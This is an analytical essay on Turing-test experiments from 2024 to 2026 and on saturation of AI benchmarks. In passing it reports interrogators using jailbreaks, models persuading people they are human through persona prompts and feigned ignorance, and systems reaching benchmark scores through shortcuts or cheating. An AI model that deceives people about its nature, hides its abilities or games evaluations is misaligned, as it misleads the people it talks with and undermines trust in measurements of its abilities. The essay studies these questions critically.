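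For a second trial, in May 2024, Jones and Bergen gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same persona, a young person who wrote very short messages, used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously.

| Witness | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Real people | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% |
| ELIZA | 22% |

Jones and Bergen set the pass mark at 50% and concluded that GPT-4 had passed. But 50% has no special meaning in a two-party test, because a model's score depends on how readily interrogators say "human". If they said it every time, ELIZA would score 100%. GPT-4's score has to be compared with that of real people, which was 13 points higher. An interrogator who met people and GPT-4 equally often would have been right about 57% of the time, slightly better than chance.

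### The three-party study

A three-party test avoids this problem because the interrogator has to choose between the two witnesses. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported such a study as a preprint. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published it in May 2026, with an additional experiment, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

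Jones and Bergen ran the study on two groups, excluding anyone who said they had taken part in a similar experiment. The first group was 126 psychology undergraduates, with an average age of 21, who received course credit. The second was 158 people, with an average age of 39, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each earned $13.75 for about 50 minutes.

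Participants played up to eight rounds, half as the interrogator and half as the human witness, and never met the same person twice. The interrogator saw a split screen that looked like a messaging app, with a person in one panel and a machine in the other. The interrogator sent the first message and could ask about anything, with a limit of 300 characters per message. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Interrogators didn't find out whether they were right until the end of the session.

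The software delayed the machine's replies by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing, so a 40-character reply took at least 12 seconds. It also showed the same "typing" animation for people and machines. Hutchens had also slowed HeX down to imitate typing in 1996.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA. Jones and Bergen dropped games in which the interrogator had barely talked to one of the witnesses, leaving 1,023 games. Half of the games lasted at least 4.2 minutes, and a typical conversation had eight messages. The table gives each machine's win rate.

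| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The figures for the two models with personas are the most reliable, because each is based on about 250 games. The other four are based on 123 to 141 games each.

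The undergraduates were better at spotting each machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this was because the students had more in common with the human witnesses and could ask about lunch spots on campus or the latest slang. Even so, the students usually judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than their fellow student, to be the human.

### How the persona was written and chosen

Even without a persona, the model was told it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. Its prompt also contained the instructions given to human players, a description of the screen, news from after its training data ended, and things other participants would know, such as how much the Prolific study paid or which psychology courses were running. For each game, the software added a common American first name, a city and the languages the witness spoke. Before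 each message, it added the current time and the time remaining.

The persona prompt included all this and added a character, a fairly introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. It also gave specific instructions on tone and language. These additions raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%.

They chose this character after trying five prompts and seven language models on turingtest.live, a website where the public could play the game. This prompt, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 performed best, so they used these in the main study. GPT-4o served only as a baseline and did not get the persona. In an earlier two-party trial, interrogators had judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time when it had a persona, so its 21% in the main study is a poor guide to what it could do.

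This was direct optimisation by selection. Five prompts and seven models make up to 35 combinations, and the top score among them was probably partly luck. The 73% doesn't include that luck, because it comes from new games with new participants. But it measures how well a selected combination worked, and an arbitrary persona might do much worse. Jones and Bergen say they don't know how far their results depend on this particular prompt.

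### What counts as a pass

Before collecting the data, Jones and Bergen decided that a model would pass if interrogators were not significantly better than chance at picking the human. To test this, they calculated how often interrogators would get at least as many right answers as the study found if they were all guessing. If this would happen very rarely, the model fails. Otherwise it passes, but a pass doesn't prove that interrogators were guessing. They may have been better than chance, which a small study is less likely to detect.

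An experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues shows that such a pass can mean little. They built a system to imitate a member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with both the system and the real person, and 13 correctly picked the person. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. Under the rule in the PNAS study, the system would have passed with a win rate of only 35%. Wellyanto and colleagues did not claim that it passed, and described the result as only suggestive.

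The same problem affects some of the PNAS results. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42% of its 76 games on Prolific, which was not significantly below chance. If it had won the same share of 254 games, the number it played with the persona, the result would have been clearly below chance. Jones and Bergen don't count the no-persona result as a robust pass, because the model failed with the undergraduates. Llama's pass with the persona is also less certain. Its 45% win rate among undergraduates has a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 55%, so students may have had some ability to identify it.

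Interrogators who click at random to collect their payment choose the machine half the time, so enough of them would let any machine pass. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. If everyone had clicked at random, ELIZA would have been judged human in about half its games, but it was judged human in only 23%.

ELIZA's score also puts an upper limit on how often interrogators guessed. If ELIZA won only when they guessed, they must have guessed in about 46% of its games, since a guesser picks it half the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some interrogators chose ELIZA for a reason, such as its rudeness. But the score doesn't show that interrogators would have noticed a subtle difference between a person and a much better program.

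GPT-4.5's result with the persona doesn't depend on this check. Random clicking pushes a win rate towards 50%, so it could only have lowered the 73%. The win rate was significantly above chance in both groups, which makes it much stronger evidence than Llama's pass.

### Three times as long

Because five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses at once, Jones and Bergen repeated the study with 205 people from Prolific, who had to use a full 15 minutes in each game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. A typical conversation in this version had 22 messages.

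| Machine | Win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | 59% | 150 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 151 |
| ELIZA | 17% | 95 |

Both language models passed again. GPT-5's win rate was on the border of being significantly above chance, and Llama's was not significantly different from chance.

GPT-5's 59% is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 reached on Prolific, but the two studies differed in both model and time limit. Llama and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison because they were in both studies. Among Prolific participants, Llama fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Chance could explain either fall on its own, but both rates fell, and interrogators in the five-minute study had also done better against Llama in longer games. Extra time probably helps interrogators a little, though 15 minutes was not enough for them to identify the person reliably.

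### Judges who only watch or listen

Many other trials don't let the judge ask anything. The largest recent example is *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October. The study collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. The three language tasks were captioning an image, naming a word associated with another word, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were estimating colours, detecting objects, and predicting where people direct their attention. In all, 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges carried out 72,191 tests.

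*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), which reports an earlier and smaller version of the project, describes how the language tests worked. Each judge saw one response at a time and marked it as human or machine.

| Task | Human responses judged human | Machine responses judged machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% |
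| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |

These judges did only slightly better than the 50% they would have averaged by guessing. That isn't very surprising for word association, since a single word gives a judge little to go on. Simple AI judges did much better than the human ones, so the responses contained differences that people had missed. Psychiatrists had missed similar differences in PARRY's transcripts when asked only which patient was the program.

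Zhang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a system imitated people and how well it scored on standard measures for the same kinds of task. This suggests that imitation is a poor proxy for ability in general, at least on tasks as narrow as these.

A live three-party test followed, using a mobile app. Each interrogator put between one and 20 questions to a person and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, then had to say which was which. Interrogators were right every time, although a version of the same model had been harder to detect than most of the others when judges only read finished conversations. In the live test, judges could choose the questions, knew from the start that they were looking for a machine, and could compare its answers with a person's. Any of these changes could have helped, and the test doesn't show which mattered most.

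In the experiments in *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications for moral and other choices and tried to tell whether a person or a language model had written them. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time.

Speech gives judges more evidence than text does. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking to nine systems that take in speech and answer aloud. They told some of the systems to play a role, such as the speaker's mother, and removed any recording in which a system revealed that it was a machine. Another 397 people listened to the recordings, most under a minute long, and judged whether the second speaker was human. These listeners also heard conversations between people and scripts read aloud by a speech synthesiser.

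| Recording | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Person talking to a machine | 84% |
| Two people talking | 70% |
| Synthesised conversation | 64% |
| All recordings | 73% |

Listeners judged the nine systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, so none came close to passing. Listeners recognized them as machines mostly by how they sounded. Raters scored them near human level for logic and for remembering what the other speaker had said, but much lower for rhythm, stress and emotion. The systems were also too formal and too quick to agree.

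Of these listeners, those most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. In the PNAS study, however, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy. Experience with AI may teach people to recognise an artificial voice more easily than artificial text, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

Griffin-Lite, a newer model from the San Francisco company Tavus, did better on video. After one-minute video calls with it, 26 of 54 people (48%) took it for a person. Only 2.4% had taken the company's previous system for a person. The figures are Tavus's own, reported in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily by 张 (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*. Tavus called this a pass, but as in the two-party trials of GPT-4, 48% means little unless we know how often the same callers would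 judge a real person to be human.

### Why GPT-4 Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand obtained the result most at odds with the PNAS study. They followed Turing's 1950 paper as closely as they could. Interrogators came in person and sat at two laptops, one connected to a human witness and the other to GPT-4 Turbo. They could talk for as long as they liked before labelling one laptop "human" and the other "computer". Of the 37 interrogators, 36 were right.

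The team also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, to find the score the machine had to match. Hardly any modern trial does this. Men fooled the interrogators in 21 of 37 games (57%), while GPT-4 Turbo fooled them in 3% of its games.

Temtsin and colleagues argue that the usual five-minute limit stops interrogators from questioning witnesses properly. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to identify the computer, and 24 to tell the man from the woman. The criticism is reasonable, but the time limit explains little of the difference in results. In their data, interrogators were not significantly more accurate in longer games. Both language models also passed in the PNAS study's 15-minute games, which were about as long as the average game against GPT-4 Turbo.

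The choice of model and prompt probably mattered more. Temtsin and colleagues picked GPT-4 Turbo because it would claim to be human, could keep this up for ten exchanges and cost less than GPT-4, not because it was good at fooling people. They told it to play a student at the university who spoke only English, but also to use "formal language" and make frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat.

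The prompt also included an instruction to wait before answering, to simulate thinking and typing. A language model can't do this by itself, because the software running it controls the timing of replies. Unless the software added a delay, the speed of the answers alone could have exposed the model.

### A pass in Finnish

In May 2026 Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen ran a test in Finnish that they expected the machine to fail. They thought Finnish would be harder for a language model than English because there is much less Finnish text to learn from. Everyday spoken Finnish also differs markedly from the formal written language. The test, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), used ChatGPT 5.2 and 36 participants, each of whom acted as a judge and a witness at the same time.

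A judge typed a question and then saw two answers appear together, one from a person and one from the model. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The judge had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict. Segersven and Henttonen counted 17 verdicts as right and 16 as wrong, and treated the other three as undecided because those judges had marked themselves uncertain.

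They took this as a pass, since the judges did no better than chance. But with only 33 clear verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 35% to 67%, so the judges might be right two times in three over a longer series. The experiment also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges could catch one. Judges who relied on colloquial language were wrong far more often than right, which is some evidence that the judges weren't simply guessing.

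The design also removed clues that might have helped the judges. Both answers appeared together, so a fast reply couldn't reveal the model. The software prompted the model to write about as much as the human witness had. Segersven and Henttonen point out that this kept judges from relying on an incidental feature of the set-up, but they don't know how much it affected the result.

They had the model write its own persona by describing the experiment and asking for a suitable prompt. The persona was a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, forgets details, sometimes dodges questions, and avoids lists and constant friendly approval. This suggests that a recent model can work out for itself how to make a character convincing. But Jones and Bergen's similar persona had been public since March 2025, so the model may have learned from descriptions of it.

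| Live three-party trial | Machine | Source of the character | Length | Machine chosen as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Randomly generated profile | 1 to 20 questions | 0% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Researchers | No limit, about 14 minutes on average | 3% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 | Researchers, best of five prompts | Up to 5 minutes | 73% |
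| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 | Same prompt | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | The model itself | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 44%, with 8% undecided |

The older models failed and the newer ones passed, but the prompts changed along with the models, and GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games without its persona. The persona doesn't explain everything, since Llama and GPT-4.5 used the same one and finished 17 points apart. Separating the two effects would require giving the slang-using persona to GPT-4 Turbo and the formal student to GPT-4.5, with the same interrogators questioning both.

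## Whether the language models' pass was gaming

The PNAS study tested GPT-4.5 with and without the persona, so its results can help show how much of the model's success came from instructions chosen to win the game. ELIZA won 23% of its games, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 36%, and GPT-4.5 with it won 73%. GPT-4.5 therefore beat ELIZA's win rate by 13 points without the persona, and the persona added another 37. On a simple Goodhart reading, the 13 points are ability and the 37 are gaming.

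### Thirteen points and thirty-seven

That split depends on which change comes first. If Jones and Bergen had first given the persona prompt to ELIZA, which only matches keywords, it would have ignored the instructions and still won about 23% of its games. Replacing ELIZA with GPT-4.5 would then have added all 50 points, and the whole gain would seem to come from the model's ability. Neither order is more correct, because the prompt is useless without a model that can follow it. The same persona raised Llama 3.1's win rate by only 18 points, from 38% to 56%.

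The 36% was also achieved with some help, because even the prompt without a persona stated GPT-4.5's goal. Jones and Bergen point out that with no prompt at all, a language model would fail for trivial reasons, such as stating that it is an AI.

GPT-4o's result is stronger evidence against the idea that the win rate measures intelligence. Without a persona it won 21% of its games, about the same as ELIZA, although it is far more capable and can write essays and working computer code. Instructions seem to affect the score far more than ability does, since GPT-4o had done well with a persona in the earlier two-party trial.

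This is poor construct validity, but the win rate would have become a worse guide to intelligence even if nobody had tried to pass the test. Jones and Bergen suggest that in 1950 a lack of intelligence looked like the main thing that would give a machine away. Computers have since become very good at sums, chess and recalling facts, so other differences between machines and people now matter more, and a machine can even give itself away by knowing too much.

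### What the judges asked

Turing imagined interrogators asking for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, but those in the PNAS study mostly chatted. In 61% of games they made small talk about things like the witness's job or day, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included a question that tested knowledge or reasoning.

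The strategies interrogators used most often were not the most accurate. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a language model abandon its instructions. The first Loebner contest had banned gibberish as trickery. Interrogators did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Models learn from a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love, so they can easily produce more of it. Jones and Bergen caution that the strange messages may not fully account for the better results, since the people who sent them may have been better interrogators anyway.

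When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Their verdicts were most accurate when they cited how directly the witness handled questions, or something the witness didn't know. One interrogator correctly picked a person who "didn't know something that any AI should know". Some chose ELIZA as the human because they found it sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

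Finnish judges made a similar mistake about style. In one game that Segersven and Henttonen describe, the judge asked what advice each witness would give their ten-year-old self. The first witness said not to worry so much about what other people think. The second recommended starting exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge decided the first was human because it had left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form.

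Judges cited colloquial language in 23 of the 178 rounds of questions, always as a sign that a witness was human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. They did better when they considered a witness's memories and tastes, or probed for known weaknesses of language models. In earlier games, in which people from one social group imitated members of another, language had been the most reliable clue. It stopped working because the new imitator, a language model, could write colloquial Finnish and the judges didn't know this.

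The English transcripts also contained clues that the interrogators missed. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, analysed 557 of Jones and Bergen's games, leaving out those with very short conversations. The interrogators had been right in 55% of them. Hasan and colleagues had GPT-5 rate each witness on 32 traits, such as whether it kept its replies short, then fitted a formula that combined the ratings. On games held back from the fitting, the formula correctly labelled 77% of witnesses as human or machine. It had an advantage, because the researchers fitted it to games with known answers, while the interrogators got no feedback until the end of their session.

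In a shorter version of the formula, with 16 traits, brief replies, typing errors and lower-case letters counted as signs of a person. With those traits held constant, slang, playful humour and friendly follow-up questions counted as signs of a machine. The persona prompt had told the models to use slang, so they may have used more of it than real people did.

### More human than people

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is the best evidence for the Goodhart reading. A machine can't be more human than a person, so a win rate well above 50% must reflect something other than being human. Jones and Bergen say that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI behave. GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than many of the human witnesses did.

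Taken literally, the 73% result means that interrogators could tell GPT-4.5 from people, because reversing each of their verdicts would have identified the machine in 73% of games. They noticed a real difference but misread what it meant.

Turing's original game can produce the same oddity. When Temtsin and colleagues ran it, the men posing as women beat the real women in more than half the games. This shows at most that the men were better at giving interrogators what they expected, not that they were more female than the women.

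Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed as witnesses, one might regularly beat the other because of personality or writing style. A machine that beats most people would then resemble an unusually convincing person. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they, too, had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. That experiment would be easy to run and would show how much of GPT-4.5's lead over the human witnesses came from the character.

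The reply explains how a machine can score above 50%, but it also means that the score depends on what interrogators happen to believe. Those beliefs are vaguest when the person is a stranger. Wellyanto and colleagues describe research that used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages to imitate that person. The imitations did far better with strangers than with people who knew the volunteer.

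### What OpenAI was trying to build

Hutchens wrote HeX to win the Loebner Prize, and Goostman's developers chose its character themselves. OpenAI built GPT-4.5, but Jones and Bergen wrote the persona. They optimised directly for the test when they chose the model and prompt. Whether OpenAI also aimed to pass the test is a separate question.

OpenAI's documents suggest that it aimed for a goal close to passing the Turing test. *Introducing GPT-4.5* says that new training techniques improved the model's "steerability, understanding of nuance, and natural conversation". Steerability is how readily a model follows instructions about its behaviour. In three comparisons, testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's 57% to 63% of the time. The *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the technical report that accompanied the release, adds that early testers found the model more natural to interact with.

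OpenAI also tried to measure this quality. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-4.5 is here for Pro users now and Plus users next week*, an OpenAI engineer said the team had assessed the model's "vibes", meaning its emotional intelligence, warmth and collaborativeness. The team used selected prompts and trainers screened for sharing its taste. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks".

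None of this mentions the Turing test, and OpenAI had little reason to train for it. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from a Cambridge research centre about an article in *Science*, says the field had largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years earlier. But the test mostly requires natural conversation, and steerability lets a model keep up a persona. A pass by Armstrong's rat-tracking machine would have been impressive because nobody had designed it to converse. GPT-4.5 falls somewhere between that machine and HeX. On OpenAI's side, its success looks like the result of training a pleasant assistant, which carried over to a closely related task.

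In some respects the training even worked against passing. Kabbach's *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that Turing's test rewards normal human intelligence, mistakes included, while companies build chatbots to be exceptional and correct. He therefore thought models like ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, though he accepted that developers could retrain them to make human-like mistakes. Jones and Bergen had already reported a pass by then, but only with a persona prompt, which is roughly what his argument implies.

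OpenAI had allowed for such prompts. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a set of rules for its models' behaviour published two weeks before GPT-4.5, includes some defaults that users and developers can override, presumably including an assistant's usual tone. The persona that ChatGPT wrote for the Finnish test overrode much of that tone. Its instructions were to avoid textbook-like structure, overly balanced arguments and understanding everything too quickly, and to write like a real person, "not like an assistant". Some of the 37 points probably came from removing habits that OpenAI had trained into the model for other purposes.

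Hasan and colleagues trained seven openly available models to seem human, using their 16-trait formula as the reward. They asked 69 people to play a doctor, talk to pairs of chatbots posing as patients, and say which seemed more human. The trained version of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, had a win rate of 62%, compared with 54% for the untrained version, though its opponents were other chatbots, not people. The trait that changed most was keeping replies short and casual, which had the largest weight in the formula. The model's scores on two tests of emotional intelligence hardly changed.

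The experiment therefore shows that direct optimisation can make a model seem more human without improving a related ability. But it came after GPT-4.5's pass and used the transcripts from that test. Hasan and colleagues say that earlier improvements in human-likeness had come mostly from larger models and broad training.

### Four characters

All the best-known programs in the test's history have played someone whose failures are easy to forgive.

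| Character | Played by | What the character excuses | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | ELIZA | Answering with a question | The program knows nothing about the world |
| Paranoid patient | PARRY | Suspicious or irrelevant replies | The program understands little of what people type |
| Boy of 13 writing in a second language | Goostman | Ignorance, bad English, changing the subject | The program has mostly stock replies |
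| Introverted young person who uses slang | GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 | Short answers, typing errors, not knowing things | The model knows too much and writes like an assistant |

The young person is a similar persona, because someone shy who is typing quickly has an excuse for saying little, and a witness who says little makes fewer mistakes. The GPT-4 persona printed in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) was "young and kind of sassy", and its prompt instructed the model not to try very hard to convince the interrogator. A witness with that attitude has a reason to brush off a difficult question. The Finnish persona's forgetfulness and evasiveness gave it similar excuses.

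Goostman's character hid a lack of ability, whereas GPT-4.5's hid knowledge. Goostman couldn't add two and two, and being 13 made that only a little less suspicious. GPT-4.5 could do the sum easily, but it could also answer many questions that an ordinary person can't, and interrogators were unusually accurate when they took ignorance as a sign of a person. Turing's imaginary machine made deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that its ability wouldn't give it away. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* describes the model as passing only by pretending to be worse than it is.

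The earlier characters also reduced the work a program had to do. Colby's judges did no better when PARRY's sentences came in random order, so the program hardly needed to respond to the interviewer. A language model playing a student has more to do than one playing itself. It has to answer whatever the interrogator asks, stay consistent and judge what this student would know. Evasion didn't help much, since judgements based on how a witness handled questions were among the most accurate.

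People find this kind of imitation difficult too. Segersven and Henttonen cite a study in which Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland struggled to pass as members of the Finnish majority. They argue that critics who call passing surface mimicry underestimate how much a person must know to talk like a member of a group. The skill can also be uneven. In a Turing test among rock climbers, a language model used the slang and got the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

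### What the critics say it measured

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, calls the test a measure of human gullibility. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he says he thinks ELIZA, Goostman and GPT-4.5's "young, slangy introvert" all exploit people's readiness to see intelligence in anything with human mannerisms. In 2014 he correctly predicted that Goostman's win would reveal little about AI. He accepts that the newer systems are better, but says that fooling many people for a few minutes falls far short of fooling a trained judge for hours.

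Gullibility alone doesn't explain the three-party results. A judge who readily believes that a machine is human will believe the same of the person in the other window, and still has to choose between them. Such judges would pick the machine about half the time, not 73% of the time. The interrogators also wrongly expected an AI to be formal, polite and correct. Marcus makes too much of ELIZA's two-point lead over GPT-4o, which had no persona. Chance could easily produce that gap, and ELIZA finished 13 points behind GPT-4.5 without a persona.

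Marcus credits the researcher Toby Ord with pointing out that the paper's fine print makes it less convincing, and the conditions do limit what the result shows. The interrogators had no special training, and Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies should pay people for correct answers and let them practise with feedback. Stored tricks tend to run out or repeat as a conversation goes on, but both language models still passed in the 15-minute replication, which answers part of the complaint about time. Nobody has yet shown what would happen with trained judges and several hours.

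Jones and Bergen admit that style played a part, but they argue that a model can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This argument is only partly convincing, because if a judge decides on the basis of lower-case letters, a model that uses them can beat a person who types carefully. Style may well have decided many games, but only when the model could hold a conversation without saying anything that revealed it was a machine, which ELIZA seldom managed.

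They also argue that needing a prompt doesn't undermine the pass, since every program needs instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is true, but in 2025 it was mostly the researchers who worked out how the models could seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to "figure out what it would take". ChatGPT wrote its own persona in the Finnish test, which weakens that objection for newer models.

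Two years before GPT-4.5's result, the philosopher Marten Kaas called the Turing test a "paradigmatic example" of Goodhart's law (Kaas 2023, in *Transcendence*). He compared it to judging how tidy a bedroom is by how many clothes are on the floor. Someone who cares only about that measure could glue the clothes to the walls. Kaas considered ELIZA's therapist and PARRY's patient shortcuts of this kind. He still defended the test as evidence of one kind of intelligence, the ability to converse, as long as the evidence comes from many long conversations on varied subjects and other findings can overturn it.

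By that standard, GPT-4.5's typing errors and slang are like clothes glued to the wall, while its sensible replies to whatever several hundred strangers typed are like real tidying. The result is reasonable evidence that the model could hold a short conversation, but much weaker evidence that it thought as people do. To establish that, Kaas would want other kinds of test as well.

Raphaël Millière, also a philosopher, argues in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* that behaviour can reveal only so much about intelligence, and that researchers should stop chasing high scores and study the mechanisms that produce them. Jones himself told Popular Science, in *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, that the test takes "a super behaviorist perspective" and that one might want to add other conditions.

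Kaas replies to this kind of objection that people credit each other with minds without looking inside, so requiring an inspection of machines would be unfair. He allows that an inspection can change the verdict. He would be less inclined to call a chess program intelligent if it relied on searching huge numbers of moves, even if it played as well as one that didn't. Researchers could settle much of the narrower question of gaming through more behavioural experiments, without inspecting the model. They could give the persona to human witnesses, try personas picked at random, or tell judges in advance that machines can make typing errors.

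Whether the pass was gaming also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Jones and Bergen now regard it mainly as a measure of how human a machine seems, and they point out that it directly measures whether a model can make people believe something false. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told UC San Diego. If the test is meant to measure intelligence, it is a serious flaw that a persona can double the win rate without making the model more intelligent. If it is meant to measure how well a model can impersonate people online, choosing the best of several personas is realistic, because a fraudster would also keep trying prompts until one worked.

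## Capability benchmarks that filled up, 2019 to 2026

A Turing test depends on what its interrogators happen to ask. Most AI benchmarks instead use a fixed set of tasks and a marking scheme. This makes systems easier to compare but, as with the Winograd schemas, also easier to train for the test. Systems now reach high scores so quickly that researchers routinely have to replace the benchmarks.

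### Set, solve and replace

Researchers set a task that people do better than machines, a system soon matches the human score, and the researchers publish a harder task. Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, calls this pattern "challenge-solve-and-replace", a phrase he credits to a 2019 paper by David Schlangen. In 2019, researchers replaced GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, with SuperGLUE. They had already replaced SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, with a second version.

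Like the Turing test, these benchmarks use human performance as the target. Hernández-Orallo points out that this target is often hard to interpret. In image recognition, for example, people supply the labels that count as correct, so a system that beats the average person may only be agreeing more often with the people who did the labelling. In other tasks, scores above the human level are possible but mean little. One program reached the maximum Pac-Man score of 999,990, almost four times the best human score he cites, but that doesn't show it was four times as capable. The Turing test has nothing beyond the human level to measure, which is why GPT-4.5's 73% win rate was so odd.

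He also distinguishes between setting a problem, solving it and checking the answer. A theorem can be very hard to prove even though its proof is fairly easy to check, while a poem is hard both to translate and to check. As machines improve, people may struggle to write problems that are hard enough or to judge the answers, so he suggests handing more of the testing to machines.

Hernández-Orallo thinks many systems reached human-level scores through shortcuts, from exploiting obscure statistical patterns in the data to plain cheating. That would make the repeated replacement of benchmarks a case of Goodhart's law, but researchers would also keep replacing them if systems were simply learning the tasks.

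### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found 29 to be highly saturated. They started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and usable leaderboards, then added others to cover a wider range of designs.

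Their index measures how tightly the five best scores on a benchmark cluster:

saturation index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap, which is a difference that chance could easily produce. If the five scores are identical, R is 0 and the index is 1. As R grows, the index falls towards 0. The team counts an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

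MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, shows how the calculation works:

1. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 99.2%, and the fifth-best scored 98.2%. The gap is 0.010.
2. The variance of a score s is usually s(1 − s) divided by the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of that number instead, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Here they divide by about 22.4, not 500.
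3. The standard error of the gap is therefore √((0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4), or about 0.034.
4. R is 0.010 / 0.034, or about 0.30.
5. The index is exp(−0.30²), or about 0.92, which is very high.

The result depends heavily on the second step. With the usual formula, the standard error would be about 0.007, R would be 1.4 and the index would be 0.14, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues used this formula for all their benchmarks, the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

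The choice of formula also partly explains one of their main findings, that benchmarks with more questions are less saturated. More questions mean a smaller standard error, which raises R and lowers the index even if the scores stay the same.

The other factor that stood out was age. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the most consistent predictors when the team considered all the factors together. Developers have had more time to optimise for older benchmarks, but several generations of better models have also been tested on them.

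### Secret, expert-written and refreshed questions

Stuart Armstrong proposed keeping variations on the Turing test secret so that nobody could build a machine to pass them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public questions and those with private ones, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so even a large difference could have gone unnoticed.

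Saturation is also the wrong measure of Armstrong's proposal. He wanted secrecy to make a high score more convincing, not to keep scores low. If models really learn mathematics, they will eventually saturate a secret mathematics test too. A fairer trial would give the same models public and secret questions of equal difficulty and compare the scores. Koretz and colleagues did something similar in schools by giving pupils a parallel form of the district's test.

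Having experts write the questions looked more promising, since expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of about the same age. Some, such as the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the leading models of 2025. But experts may just write harder questions, which would delay saturation without making the scores more meaningful. Benchmarks written by paid online workers also tended to be older, which makes the comparison less certain.

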